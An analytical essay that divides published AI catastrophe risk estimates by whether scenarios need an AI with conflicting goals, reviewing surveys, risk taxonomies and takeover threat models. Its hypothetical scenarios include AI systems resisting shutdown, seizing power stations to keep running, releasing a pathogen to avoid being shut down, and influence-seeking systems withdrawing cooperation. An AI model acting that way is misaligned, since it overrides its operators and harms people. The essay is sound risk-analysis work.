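# How much of the estimated risk of AI catastrophe depends on AI having goals of its own

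## What the published estimates measure and what is being divided

Researchers answering surveys and public figures giving interviews usually estimate the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) as a single number, such as a 10% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. That number combines the probabilities of very different futures. In some, an AI system works against the people who built it. In others, a terrorist group designs a pathogen with AI's help, or two automated armies go to war over a false alarm. If someone puts the risk at 10%, how many of those ten percentage points require an AI with goals of its own?

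The answer matters most to people who doubt that a machine can have goals at all. If they are right, the 10% estimate might be too high, or it might not need to change, depending on which futures it includes and on what it takes for a machine to have a goal.

### Outcome, date and condition

Two figures of 10% from 2026 have little in common except the number. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers to 241 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The median answer was 10%. The question concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date and no conditions. (Kauk warns that the outputs of a model are not beliefs and probably echo what people have published, so nobody should count them as 241 more opinions.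 The 1,321 human researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.)

The other 10% appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. It is the median probability the experts gave that, if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, AI will directly cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The outcome, date and condition all differ from Kauk's.

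The outcome in Kauk's question is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future or of its potential. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes it more briefly as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, and counts a permanent dystopia as one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment. It notes that permanent disempowerment does not require a disaster, since people could stay numerous and prosperous while losing any say over where civilization is going.

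The outcome in the expert survey is a global catastrophe, which in forecasting surveys of this kind means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is more than 800 million people at today's population.

Neither global catastrophe nor existential catastrophe is a subset of the other. A pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity, after which the survivors rebuild, is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A slow, irreversible handover of decisions to machines is an existential catastrophe, though it might kill nobody. The choice of outcome therefore affects each cause's share of the estimated risk as well as the total. Deliberate pandemics will probably make up a larger share of an estimate of mass death than of an estimate of permanent loss, and the reverse is probably true for loss of control. Asking what share of AI risk comes from a given cause makes sense only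 once the outcome is specified.

Some studies use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts, counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, and the median expert answered 62%. These figures aren't comparable with estimates of extinction risk, though the word "catastrophic" can make them seem so.

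The period an estimate covers can matter as much as the outcome it measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment from April and May 2023 with 11 people sceptical of AI risk, mostly forecasters with strong track records, and 11 specialists who were worried about it. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the median sceptic gave existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a probability of 0.12%, and the median worried participant gave it 20%. When the organisers widened the outcome to include major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being, and extended the horizon to a thousand years, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried participants.

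That comparison widens the outcome and lengthens the horizon at the same time, so it cannot separate the two effects. Other answers suggest that the longer horizon accounts for much of the difference. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected it around 2450, so a cutoff of 2100 includes most of what the worried group fears but very little of what the sceptics do.

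An estimate's conditions are easily lost when it is quoted. The expert panel's median estimate for global catastrophe by 2100 is 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. By 2030, the figures are 1% and 0.08%. A simple example with 100 equally likely futures shows how a condition changes a number. In 50 of them people build advanced AI, and in 10 of those 50 it leads to an existential catastrophe. The other 50 contain no AI catastrophe, so the risk is 10% overall and 20% if advanced AI is built.

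- The probability of catastrophe is 10 in 100, or 10%.
- The probability of catastrophe *given that people build advanced AI* is 10 in 50, or 20%.

The second figure is a conditional probability, meaning that it counts only the futures in which people build advanced AI. The usual notation is P(catastrophe | advanced AI), where the bar means "given". The same person could publish either 10% or 20% without changing their opinions, and a reader who missed the words "if people build advanced AI" would mistake the two figures for a disagreement.

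The order of the terms also matters. P(advanced AI | catastrophe) is 10 in 10, or 100%, because every catastrophe in this example happens in a future with advanced AI. This figure doesn't measure how likely catastrophe is. A share is this kind of conditional probability, the proportion of catastrophic futures that have some feature.

AI's share of the risk also depends on how fast AI is assumed to progress. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same respondent's probability of a global catastrophe from any cause. For the median expert, AI accounted for about two-thirds of the total under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. These figures measure AI's share of all catastrophe risk, whereas the question here is how much of the AI risk depends on AI having its own goals. That share should also be smaller under slow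 progress. AI in that scenario remains a capable assistant to human workers, so a system with its own goals would have much less ability to pursue them, while people could still use it to do harm. Sienicki and Sienicki are right that estimates with different conditions, time horizons or endpoints cannot be combined directly.

### Four causes

Most attempts to divide AI risk do so by cause. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses four causes, and its examples are a good introduction to three of them.

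- *Misuse*: people deliberately use AI to cause harm. A hacker gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure.
- *Misalignment*: an AI system's behaviour is directed at outcomes that its developers or users did not intend. A system gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it has the information to tell that they are false.
- *Accident*: harm that nobody intended comes from error or malfunction, and the system is not working towards any conflicting goal. An AI system that runs a power grid has no record that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout.
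- *Structural risk*: the harm comes from the incentives and the dependence that AI creates, with no single culprit or fault. Shah and colleagues' test is whether a change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the clearest example of structural risk. Competing armies each hand more decisions to automated weapons because their rivals are doing so, until an accident can grow into a war before any human has time to intervene. This could happen even if no general wanted a war and every weapon worked as designed.

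The blackout and the other examples show who or what is at fault, but a catastrophe that killed 800 million people would need the same pattern on a vastly larger scale.

Other authors divide the risks differently, in ways that matter for the question about goals. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control over AI under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. A "malfunction" share based on that scheme would combine the power-grid case with the case of an AI that works against its makers, which the question about goals needs to keep separate. Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate category for "rogue AIs", but their malicious use category includes people who deliberately release uncontrolled AI agents, and their category for competitive races includes evolutionary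 pressure that could breed selfish traits into AI systems. Some catastrophes in each of those two categories would therefore involve an AI that pursues aims no human gave it.

Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything. They give the case of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This could count as misuse or misalignment. The ambiguity hardly matters to a company choosing safeguards, since it can apply both kinds, but it matters a lot to someone who wants shares that add up to 100%. Even a clean division by cause would show only which party was at fault, not what the machine had to be like for the harm to happen.

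### Real goals and as-if goals

Shah and colleagues define misalignment as harm that an AI system *knowingly* causes against its developer's intent. A reader may object that a computer program knows nothing. This objection reflects deflationism, the view that AI systems lack real beliefs, desires and goals, and that talk of them is at most a convenient way of speaking. Forms of deflationism differ on how much such talk can explain.

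Spectators say that a chess program wants to trap the queen. A deflationist replies that the program doesn't want anything; it computes scores for positions and picks the move that leads to the best one. The two sides can still agree about everything that happens on the board, including the loss of the queen. If the opponent blocks one line of attack, the program finds another, until it wins or runs out of resources. An *as-if goal* is behaviour that steers reliably towards an outcome under changing conditions, whether or not anything mental lies behind it. A real goal would be a state of mind that the system actually has.

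Much of the literature on AI risk needs only as-if goals, even where its vocabulary suggests otherwise. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility. A system that selects actions because they improve its chances of completing a task may, in some settings, select actions that gain it resources or keep it running, and we don't need ambition to explain this. Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" in their definition, but they say in a footnote that they use "a very expansive notion of what it means to know something", which includes a bias that a system has picked up in training, like an instinct. A deflationist could rewrite the definition without mental words, and it would cover much the same cases.

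A better reply for the deflationist is that a system without real goals may not steer very reliably. It might do well at chess, where the rules never change, but fail over months of effort in a world full of people trying to stop it. This is a claim about what machines can do, so evidence could support or refute it, and if it is true, the risk is lower. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) makes a similar argument in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He holds that present AI systems only get better at objectives that people supply, while human thought draws on judgment, taste and agency that do not appear to reduce to algorithms. He therefore expects fundamental advances in AI to remain human work for the foreseeable future, which would rule out machines that improve themselves at an ever faster rate.

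But that argument depends mainly on its forecast about capability. Someone could accept everything Klainerman says about human minds and still expect machines to steer events well enough to be dangerous. It is also not very reassuring that people supply the objectives, because what they write down can differ from what they meant.

### Three different shares

Return to the 100 futures and the 10 that end in catastrophe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they divide like this:

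- 5 could not have happened unless an AI system pursued, at least as if, a goal that conflicted with human intentions.
- 3 needed an AI able to pursue goals over many steps, but people set the goals. A terrorist group, for instance, orders an AI agent to run its weapons programme from start to finish.
- 2 could have happened with AI that only produced outputs on request.

A factor's *necessary-condition share* is the fraction of catastrophe probability that lies in scenarios that would not occur without that factor. The share is 5 in 10, or 50%, for misaligned goals and 8 in 10, or 80%, for goal-directed machines, whoever chose the goal. The first share cannot exceed the second, because a machine with the wrong goal is still pursuing a goal. It is smaller whenever some of the possible catastrophes involve machines pursuing harmful goals that people gave them. Concluding that 80% of the risk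 is misalignment because "80% of the risk needs AI agents" would therefore misclassify the three catastrophes in 10 that people ordered.

The share of the estimate that requires AI to have a real mind depends on whether a machine without a mind can do what a machine with one would do, which the division into 5, 3 and 2 doesn't settle. If as-if goals are enough for all eight futures, the share is zero, and a proof that AI systems have no real goals would leave the estimate at 10%. If dangerous steering somehow required a mind, the share would be 80%, and the same proof would lower the estimate to 2%, assuming nothing else went wrong in those eight futures. Anyone who wants to lower the estimate because AI has no real goals therefore has to argue that a machine without a mind couldn't do what a machine with one would.

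## Sorting scenarios by what they require of the AI system

Dividing a real estimate the way that example divides its ten catastrophes requires assigning each scenario behind the estimate to one of the three lines. A test with two substitutions can sort most scenarios. It changes the AI system and leaves the people as they are, whereas most classifications of AI risk look for the person or process at fault.

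### The test

1. Describe the scenario in enough detail to show what the AI system does at each stage and who asked for it. "AI causes a pandemic" is too vague to sort.
2. Replace the system with an equally capable one that steers only towards what its operator intended. If the catastrophe no longer happens, the scenario needed a conflicting goal and belongs to *group A*, the misaligned-goal scenarios.
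3. If the catastrophe still happens, also take away the system's ability to pursue any goal over many steps, so that it only produces an output when someone asks for one. If the catastrophe now fails to happen, the scenario belongs to *group B*, the human-directed agent scenarios. If it happens anyway, the scenario belongs to *group C*, the goal-free scenarios.

The same virus, causing the same symptoms, can appear in scenarios from all three groups. In a group C version, a cult's biologist asks a chatbot how to make the virus more contagious, then does the laboratory work herself. In a group B version, the cult has no biologist and tells an AI agent to get the virus made, and the agent spends months ordering materials, hiring contract laboratories and working around failures. In a group A version, no person wants a weapon, but a drug company's research agent releases the virus because a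 pandemic would keep people from shutting it down.

Here, a system has a "goal" if it behaves as though it has one, so people can apply the test and should get the same answer whether or not they believe machines have minds.

The test uses the intentions of the operator, meaning whoever gives the system its instructions. An agent that builds a bioweapon on a terrorist's orders acts against the intentions of the company that trained it and of nearly everyone else. If those intentions counted, every deliberate misuse of an agent would fall into group A.

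Whether the catastrophe "still happens" is often a matter of degree. If a cult would succeed in 10 of 100 attempts with an agent, but in only 2 of those 10 with a chatbot, then 2 of the successes belong to group C and 8 to group B. A scenario that seems to fit two groups often combines different cases that can be sorted separately.

### Why the usual taxonomies sort differently

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) added "structure" to the older categories of accident and misuse. They also use a counterfactual, but they change the people involved. Misuse risks could be reduced by changing a malicious person's motives or access, and accident risks by changing an engineer's competence or caution. Structural risks are those that neither change would reduce much.

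Their main example of structural risk is nuclear. As AI gets better at tracking submarines and missile launchers, governments start to fear that they couldn't retaliate after a first strike, so in a crisis even a defensive government feels pressure to strike early. This scenario belongs to group C because the fighting might involve no AI at all. Competitive pressure could also push a company to release a system that turns out to have a conflicting goal, which would be equally structural but belongs to group A.

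Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The apparent accident therefore had structural causes. A catastrophe of this form would belong to group B whether it is called accidental or structural, because the car had no conflicting goal and was making a trip that people had set.

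Negligence doesn't change how a scenario is sorted either. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant takes the argument to be that negligent but unintended events, which fall between accident and misuse, could account for most of the probability of existential catastrophe. A scenario in which a company carelessly deploys a system with a conflicting goal belongs in group A, while one in which a company carelessly publishes a pathogen-design tool belongs in group C. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes the related point that structural risk overlaps with the older categories of accident and misuse.

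Hendrycks and colleagues divide the sources of risk into four kinds of cause: intentional (malicious use), environmental (the AI race), accidental (organisational risks) and internal (rogue AIs). Only the internal cause lies in the AI system itself. Under malicious use, they describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a system that designed non-toxic drug molecules and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The system only proposed molecules, so an attack that used them would fall into group C. Organisational risks include the leak or theft of a model, and the group for such a scenario depends on what the model can do and who ends up with it.

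The MIT AI Risk Repository looks more promising because it classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused them and whether the harm was intentional. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications. It lists 41% as caused by AI and 39% as caused by humans, with the rest unclear or other. By intent, 34% are intentional and 35% unintentional, and the rest are again unclear or other.

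The repository's codes "AI" and "intentional" do not together identify group A. "Intentional" means that the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whoever set the goal. An agent that carries out a terrorist's plan could therefore receive both codes. A system that causes a disaster as an unexpected side effect of pursuing a conflicting goal would count as unintentional, although it belongs to group A.

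The repository's percentages are also shares of entries, so they reflect how often the source documents list a risk, not how likely it is. The subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which is close to group A, holds 7% of the entries.

*Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, has the scheme closest to the test. It distinguishes malign AI agents, bad human actors empowered by AI, AI labour that people misdirect against everyone's goals, and competition that ends badly for all parties. This separates group A fairly well, but it doesn't specify whether the bad human actors need an agent.

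Nobody built these schemes around the two substitutions, so the groups in the table are inferences from definitions and examples.

| Scheme | Category | Group | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Splits: B, C | Whether the user needs an agent or only answers |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accidents | Splits: A, B, C | Whether the unintended behaviour steers towards something or is plain error |
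| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Structure | Splits: A, B, C | What the pressure leads people to deploy |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Splits: A, B, C | Whether a released agent keeps to its orders; whether there is an agent at all |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | Splits: A, B, C | Selfish traits in AI systems (A), delegated decisions (B), faster human error (C) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organisational risks | Splits: A, B, C | What leaks or fails |
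| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs | A | Some flawed-measure cases are doubtful |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional | Splits: B, C | Whether the person needs an agent |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, unintentional | Splits: A, B, C | Whether the mistake gave the system a conflicting goal |
| Slattery and colleagues | AI, intentional | Splits: A, B | Who set the goal |
| Slattery and colleagues | AI, unintentional | Splits: A, B, C | Side effect of a conflicting goal, or malfunction |
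| Slattery and colleagues | Subdomain: AI pursuing its own goals | A | |
| Slattery and colleagues | Subdomain: dangerous capabilities | Splits: A, B, C | The definition covers malicious people, misaligned systems and failures |
| AI Impacts | Malign AI agents | A | |
| AI Impacts | Bad human actors | Splits: B, C | Whether they need an agent |
| AI Impacts | Misdirected AI labour | Splits: B, C | Whether the error is in a delegated task or in an answer |
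| AI Impacts | Destructive competition | Splits: A, B, C | What the competition selects for |

Only three rows fall into a single group, and all three fall into group A. An estimate broken down by one of these schemes can therefore give a rough minimum for group A, but it can't show how much of the remaining risk requires agents.

### Catastrophes in which the AI obeys

Some scenarios outside group A may end in existential catastrophe. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, which Martin wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, collects scenarios in which human decisions are the main cause. "Transformative" AI is AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society. Martin leaves out every scenario in which the AI clearly and directly works against its operators' decisions. That exclusion is close to step 2 of the test, so most of the remaining scenarios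 should belong to groups B and C.

The clearest group B case is Martin's "Authoritarian Pivotal Act". A company secretly builds a superintelligent AI that is aligned with the company's wishes. Fearing that a rival will do the same, the company uses the system to dominate the economy, neutralise the world's armed forces and set up a world government that nobody can remove. Step 2 doesn't change this scenario, because the AI is already obedient. Step 3 prevents it, because a company with only a very good question-answering machine would still need its own army to take over.

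In "21st Century Visigoths", persuasion tools, cyberweapons and AI-designed pathogens spread until millions of people have access to weapons of mass destruction. Most of this requires only that AI systems produce outputs on request, so the scenario belongs largely to group C.

Martin scored scenarios from 1 to 10 for plausibility and severity, but says the scores rest on initial intuition, not rigorous evidence, so they can't be used to calculate shares of the risk. Martin considers scenarios of gradual decay likely but seldom existential in themselves, with the spread of weapons as the exception. For example, "Misaligned Metrics", in which unreliable AI spreads through medicine, finance and welfare offices, gets 7 for plausibility but only 2 for severity. Martin rates war as the biggest threat overall. If these judgments are right, group C should make up a smaller share of existential risk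 than the number of its scenarios suggests.

### Automated war, released agents and flawed measures

Automated war scenarios often don't belong in group B, even though they involve many machines following orders. In Martin's "Catalytic Conflict", Russia's AI monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise and triggers a false alarm, NATO launches a pre-emptive strike, and the war escalates through AI-driven drones to tactical nuclear weapons. A monitoring system that classifies radar signals answers the same request repeatedly, which isn't pursuing a goal over many steps. A sorter who thinks the false alarm and the nuclear weapons would be enough for catastrophe without the drones will choose group C, while one who thinks the drones turned a limited war into a catastrophic one will choose group B.

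A scenario can unfold quickly without requiring an AI agent. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites the Flash Crash of May 2010 as a historical parallel for gradual loss of control. One large sell order and the reactions of high-frequency trading algorithms erased almost $1 trillion in market value, and prices rebounded, all within half an hour. None of this required a long-term plan. Automated launch systems could fail in much the same way, with each side's program reacting to the other's before anyone could intervene.

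When a malicious person releases an agent, the scenario's group depends on whether the agent follows its orders. If someone tells an agent to cause as many deaths as possible and it does, the scenario belongs to group B. If someone releases an agent to embarrass a government and it starts seizing power stations to keep itself running, step 2 prevents the catastrophe and the scenario belongs to group A. Sorters will disagree about vague orders such as "spread and survive", because almost anything the agent does could count as obedience. A sensible rule is to ask whether the person would have stopped the agent at the decisive moment if they could have.

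Scenarios are also hard to sort when a well-meaning operator chooses a flawed measure. Suppose a police department tells an AI system to reduce reported crime, and the system discourages people from reporting it. This scenario belongs to group A, although the department specified the goal, which suggests group B. Step 2 substitutes a system that steers towards what the operator *intended*, which was less crime, and that system would not suppress reports.

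That answer holds only if the system itself chooses actions to improve the measure. If software merely ranks neighbourhoods by expected crime reports, and officers act to improve the figures, the people are optimising the flawed measure and the scenario belongs to group C. Some systems fall between these two cases because they choose actions only to a limited degree. Commenting on Clarke (2020), *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Donald Hobson argues that a law-enforcement AI faces no sharp line between funding education programmes and rewiring people's brains. How far it goes depends on how strongly it optimises. Scenarios in which a system strongly optimises a bad measure are therefore both the most likely to be catastrophic and the most clearly in group A.

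### The two stories in *What failure looks like*

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two catastrophes that differ from the usual picture of a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise.

The second story is easier to sort because it depends on AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because that is how it gains influence. Such systems make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. Then they stop cooperating, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster.

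Step 2 removes the influence-seeking but leaves the war and some of the failures in place. Christiano distinguishes this story from ordinary accidents and conflicts because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people probably can't get rid of them. The story therefore belongs in group A. Someone sorting the scenarios would have a reason to move part of it to another group only if they thought the failures would be fatal by themselves.

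In the first story, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces improve people's sense of security by hiding their own failures. People correct the measures until the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning. Eventually, humans lose any real ability to influence where society is going.

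Christiano presents both stories as what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. This favours group A, because AI that pursued real security would prevent the damage. The case for group B or C is that many police chiefs and executives already want the better number. If they knowingly order it, the AI does what its operator intended and the damage still occurs.

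Whether the damage is permanent may decide the question, since temporary damage is not an existential catastrophe. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman doubted that the intermediate state would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything, including control of military force. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps on the order of a year later. On this view, the first story becomes an existential catastrophe only if it leads to something like the second, which is a good reason to put it in group A.

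Informed people can disagree widely about how to sort a scenario. In the same discussion, Wei Dai proposed one in which AI-powered propaganda makes everyone effectively insane. Christiano treated this as a separate problem from intent alignment, while Dai thought it was an extreme case of Christiano's first story. Dai hadn't specified who was running the propaganda or what they wanted from it, which are the details step 1 requires.

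### Gradual disempowerment

The hardest case to sort is a slow loss of human influence in which no AI system rebels. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Workers receive about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Firms that keep people in charge are outcompeted by firms that don't. The winners then use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse.

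Kulveit and colleagues say that this scenario does not require AI systems to coordinate to seek power, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it. If they are right, the scenario remains after step 2 and is not in group A.

In step 3, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over investment, supply chains and much of government at a speed and scale that humans can't oversee. A machine that waits for requests can't run a company, so this version belongs to group B. In a milder version, managers and ministers stay in their jobs and approve whatever the software recommends. That version would belong to group C, but it is less clearly irreversible, because they could still refuse. It also may not last long. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.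 With such progress, someone will sooner or later replace the minister's software with an agent.

One argument for group A treats the economy itself as the misaligned system, and Kulveit and colleagues do use "alignment" for societies as well as machines. But the test replaces AI systems, and an economy isn't one. A better argument starts from the end of their scenario, where almost all economic activity might serve "human-irrelevant goals". If no owner, voter or customer wants that outcome, the machines must at some point have stopped pursuing what their operators intended.

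Kulveit and colleagues can answer that each system may serve its own operator faithfully while competition among the operators leads to an outcome that none of them wants. Arms races between humans already work like this. But Shulman's argument also applies here, since faithful and very capable advisers would presumably warn their users about that outcome and help them negotiate to avoid it. Someone who expects those warnings to succeed should put gradual disempowerment in group A, because it would then happen only if the advisers were not faithful, while someone who expects competition to lead there anyway should put it in group B. Group B fits the scenario as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, but an estimate that gives this scenario a lot of weight should come with two figures for group A, one including the scenario and one excluding it.

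## Using surveys that ask which cause is most likely

A survey could measure group A's share of the risk directly by asking people to suppose that AI has caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% among the ways it could have happened. The main survey of researchers that came close to this dates from August 2020. Later surveys instead asked for the single most likely cause, put differently worded questions to different people, or asked which problems deserve more effort. Readers can easily mistake these results for shares of the risk.

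### The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their survey to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published a summary in 2021. The survey asked how likely each of five scenarios was, given that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred:

- *Superintelligence*: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
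- *Influence-seeking*: many AI systems that training has accidentally made to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. This is the second story in Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
- *Easy-to-measure goals*: AI systems pursue what is easy to measure, not what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future. This is Christiano's first story, without the cases in which either of the scenarios above also occurs.
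- *War*: people fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI.
- *Misuse*: someone intentionally misuses AI, outside a war of that kind.

Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios". The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18% for the five, and 25% for "other".

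The median respondent gave the first three scenarios, in which misaligned AI takes control of the future, a total of 50%. The separate medians add up to at most 37.5%, which is possible because medians don't add up the way means do. Suppose three people each put 60% on a different one of the three scenarios and 5% on each of the other two. The median for each scenario is 5%, so the medians add up to 15%, although each person's total is 70%.

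Means are therefore the better figures to group. If each of the five scenarios gets 15% and "other" gets 25%, the total is 100%.

| Scenario | Approximate mean | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 15% | A |
| Influence-seeking | 15% | A |
| Easy-to-measure goals | 15% | A, unless people knowingly order the better number |
| War | 15% | B or C |
| Misuse | 15% | B or C, apart from released agents that stop following orders |
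| Other | 25% | Unknown |

Group A's share is 30% if it includes only the first two scenarios, 45% if the easy-to-measure goals are added, and 70% if everything under "other" is added too. The summary gives the five means only as a range, so the true figures could be a few percentage points higher or lower. Allowing for that, the same 75 people's answers can put group A's share anywhere from 28% to 72%, depending on which scenarios it includes.

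The wording of the easy-to-measure scenario weakens one argument for putting it in group A. Shulman and Christiano expected the first story to end in a robot takeover, but this survey counted any case that ended that way under another scenario. The easy-to-measure scenario therefore covers only a permanent loss of some influence without a takeover. An answer belongs in group A if the respondent pictured AI systems gaming the measure by themselves, but in group B or C if the respondent pictured executives and officials using AI to chase bad measures.

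The "other" category is harder to classify. Some respondents described what they had in mind, but most of those scenarios had no public write-up. Someone who feared a gradual loss of human influence with no rebellious AI would have had to put it either under "other" or under easy-to-measure goals. The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Even a nuclear war that involved no AI would count if a well-aligned AI would have prevented it but nobody had built one. The researchers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases, though they doubted that many respondents had thought of them.

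Excluding "other" and rescaling the rest to 100% gives group A a 60% share if it includes the easy-to-measure scenario and 40% if it doesn't. This assumes that the unnamed scenarios divide between the groups in the same proportions as the named ones, but respondents presumably used "other" for scenarios unlike the five listed.

The 30% for war and misuse can't be split between groups B and C because neither description specifies whether the people involved need an AI agent or just answers from an AI.

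### What the averages hide

Although the averages were nearly equal, the typical respondent did not think the five scenarios were about equally likely. 64% of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less, and every option had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers selected at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die).

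In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the full paper, Scott Alexander adds that people's concerns varied somewhat by field. Those in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while those in technical work worried more about failures to solve hard optimisation problems. Judging from the graphs, he puts the difference at something like 10% versus 15%.

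The post also gives the respondents' estimates of the overall risk of an AI catastrophe, which ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. This range makes it hard to apply the shares to a published risk estimate, because one respondent might put the total risk at 1% and attribute all of it to misuse, while another might put it at 50% and attribute all of it to misaligned AI.

- The average of their *shares* for misaligned AI is 50%, since one says 0% and the other says 100%.
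- The average of their *probabilities* of catastrophe is 25.5%, of which 25 percentage points come from misaligned AI. Its share of that average is 98%.

Each mean in the 2021 summary is the average share of the risk that respondents assigned to one cause. Multiplying it by a survey's average estimate of the total risk gives the average risk from that cause only if people with high and low estimates divide the risk in much the same way. The summary doesn't show whether they do.

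The division is easy to overlook, as Alexander does. He reports the 10% as the chance of any AI-related catastrophe, but then concludes that people in the field mostly give about a 10% chance to *unaligned* AI causing human extinction. The median respondent put only half of the catastrophe probability on the misaligned-AI scenarios, so the figure for those alone should be nearer 5%, and the figure for extinction lower still.

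The survey is best read as a record of what some researchers thought at the time. Its respondents had already chosen to work on AI risk, so they don't represent AI researchers in general, and they answered more than two years before ChatGPT launched. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario. Some may have done so only because they came to think another catastrophe would happen first, which would lower the scenario's share without making it less plausible.

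### When language models have to choose one cause

In a much newer survey, Kauk asked 241 language models to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI and to name its most likely primary cause. The options for the cause were the four categories from Hendrycks and colleagues, in random order. At the models' default settings, 88% of the answers named rogue AI, 10% the AI race, 1% organisational risks and, after rounding, 0% malicious use.

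These percentages are shares of first choices, so they don't show how much probability a model would put on each cause. A model that gives rogue AI 40% and each of the other three causes 20% has to answer "rogue AI". If all 241 models divided the risk that way, the survey would report 100% for rogue AI, even though each model gave it 40%.

Even if every answer expressed a real opinion, the 88% is compatible with an average share for rogue AI of anywhere from about 22% to 94%. The largest of four shares must be at least 25%, so the average would be about 22% if rogue AI got just over 25% in the answers that named it and nothing in the others. It would be about 94% if rogue AI got the whole probability in the answers that named it and just under half in the rest.

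The same arithmetic could explain why malicious use got 0% from the models, when the human researchers in 2020 gave misuse a mean of 15% and war another 15%. If a survey asks only for the most likely cause, a cause that every respondent ranks second gets 0%. The models' views might differ from the researchers', but a survey in this format can't show whether they do.

The instructions also made models more likely to choose rogue AI. Kauk noted in the prompt that the causes can interact and told each model to choose "the most important driver". If competition pushes a company to release a system that then turns against people, either the race or the rogue system could count as the driver, but the rogue system is the more obvious choice because it does the killing. The categories also don't match group A exactly, since malicious use and the AI race both include some cases that belong in group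 A.

The larger problem, which Kauk acknowledges, is that the models probably repeat what people have published, perhaps including researchers' answers to the same survey question. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers or the like. Much of the writing about extinction from AI discusses loss of control, so agreement among models trained on it is better evidence of what the literature covers than of the risk itself.

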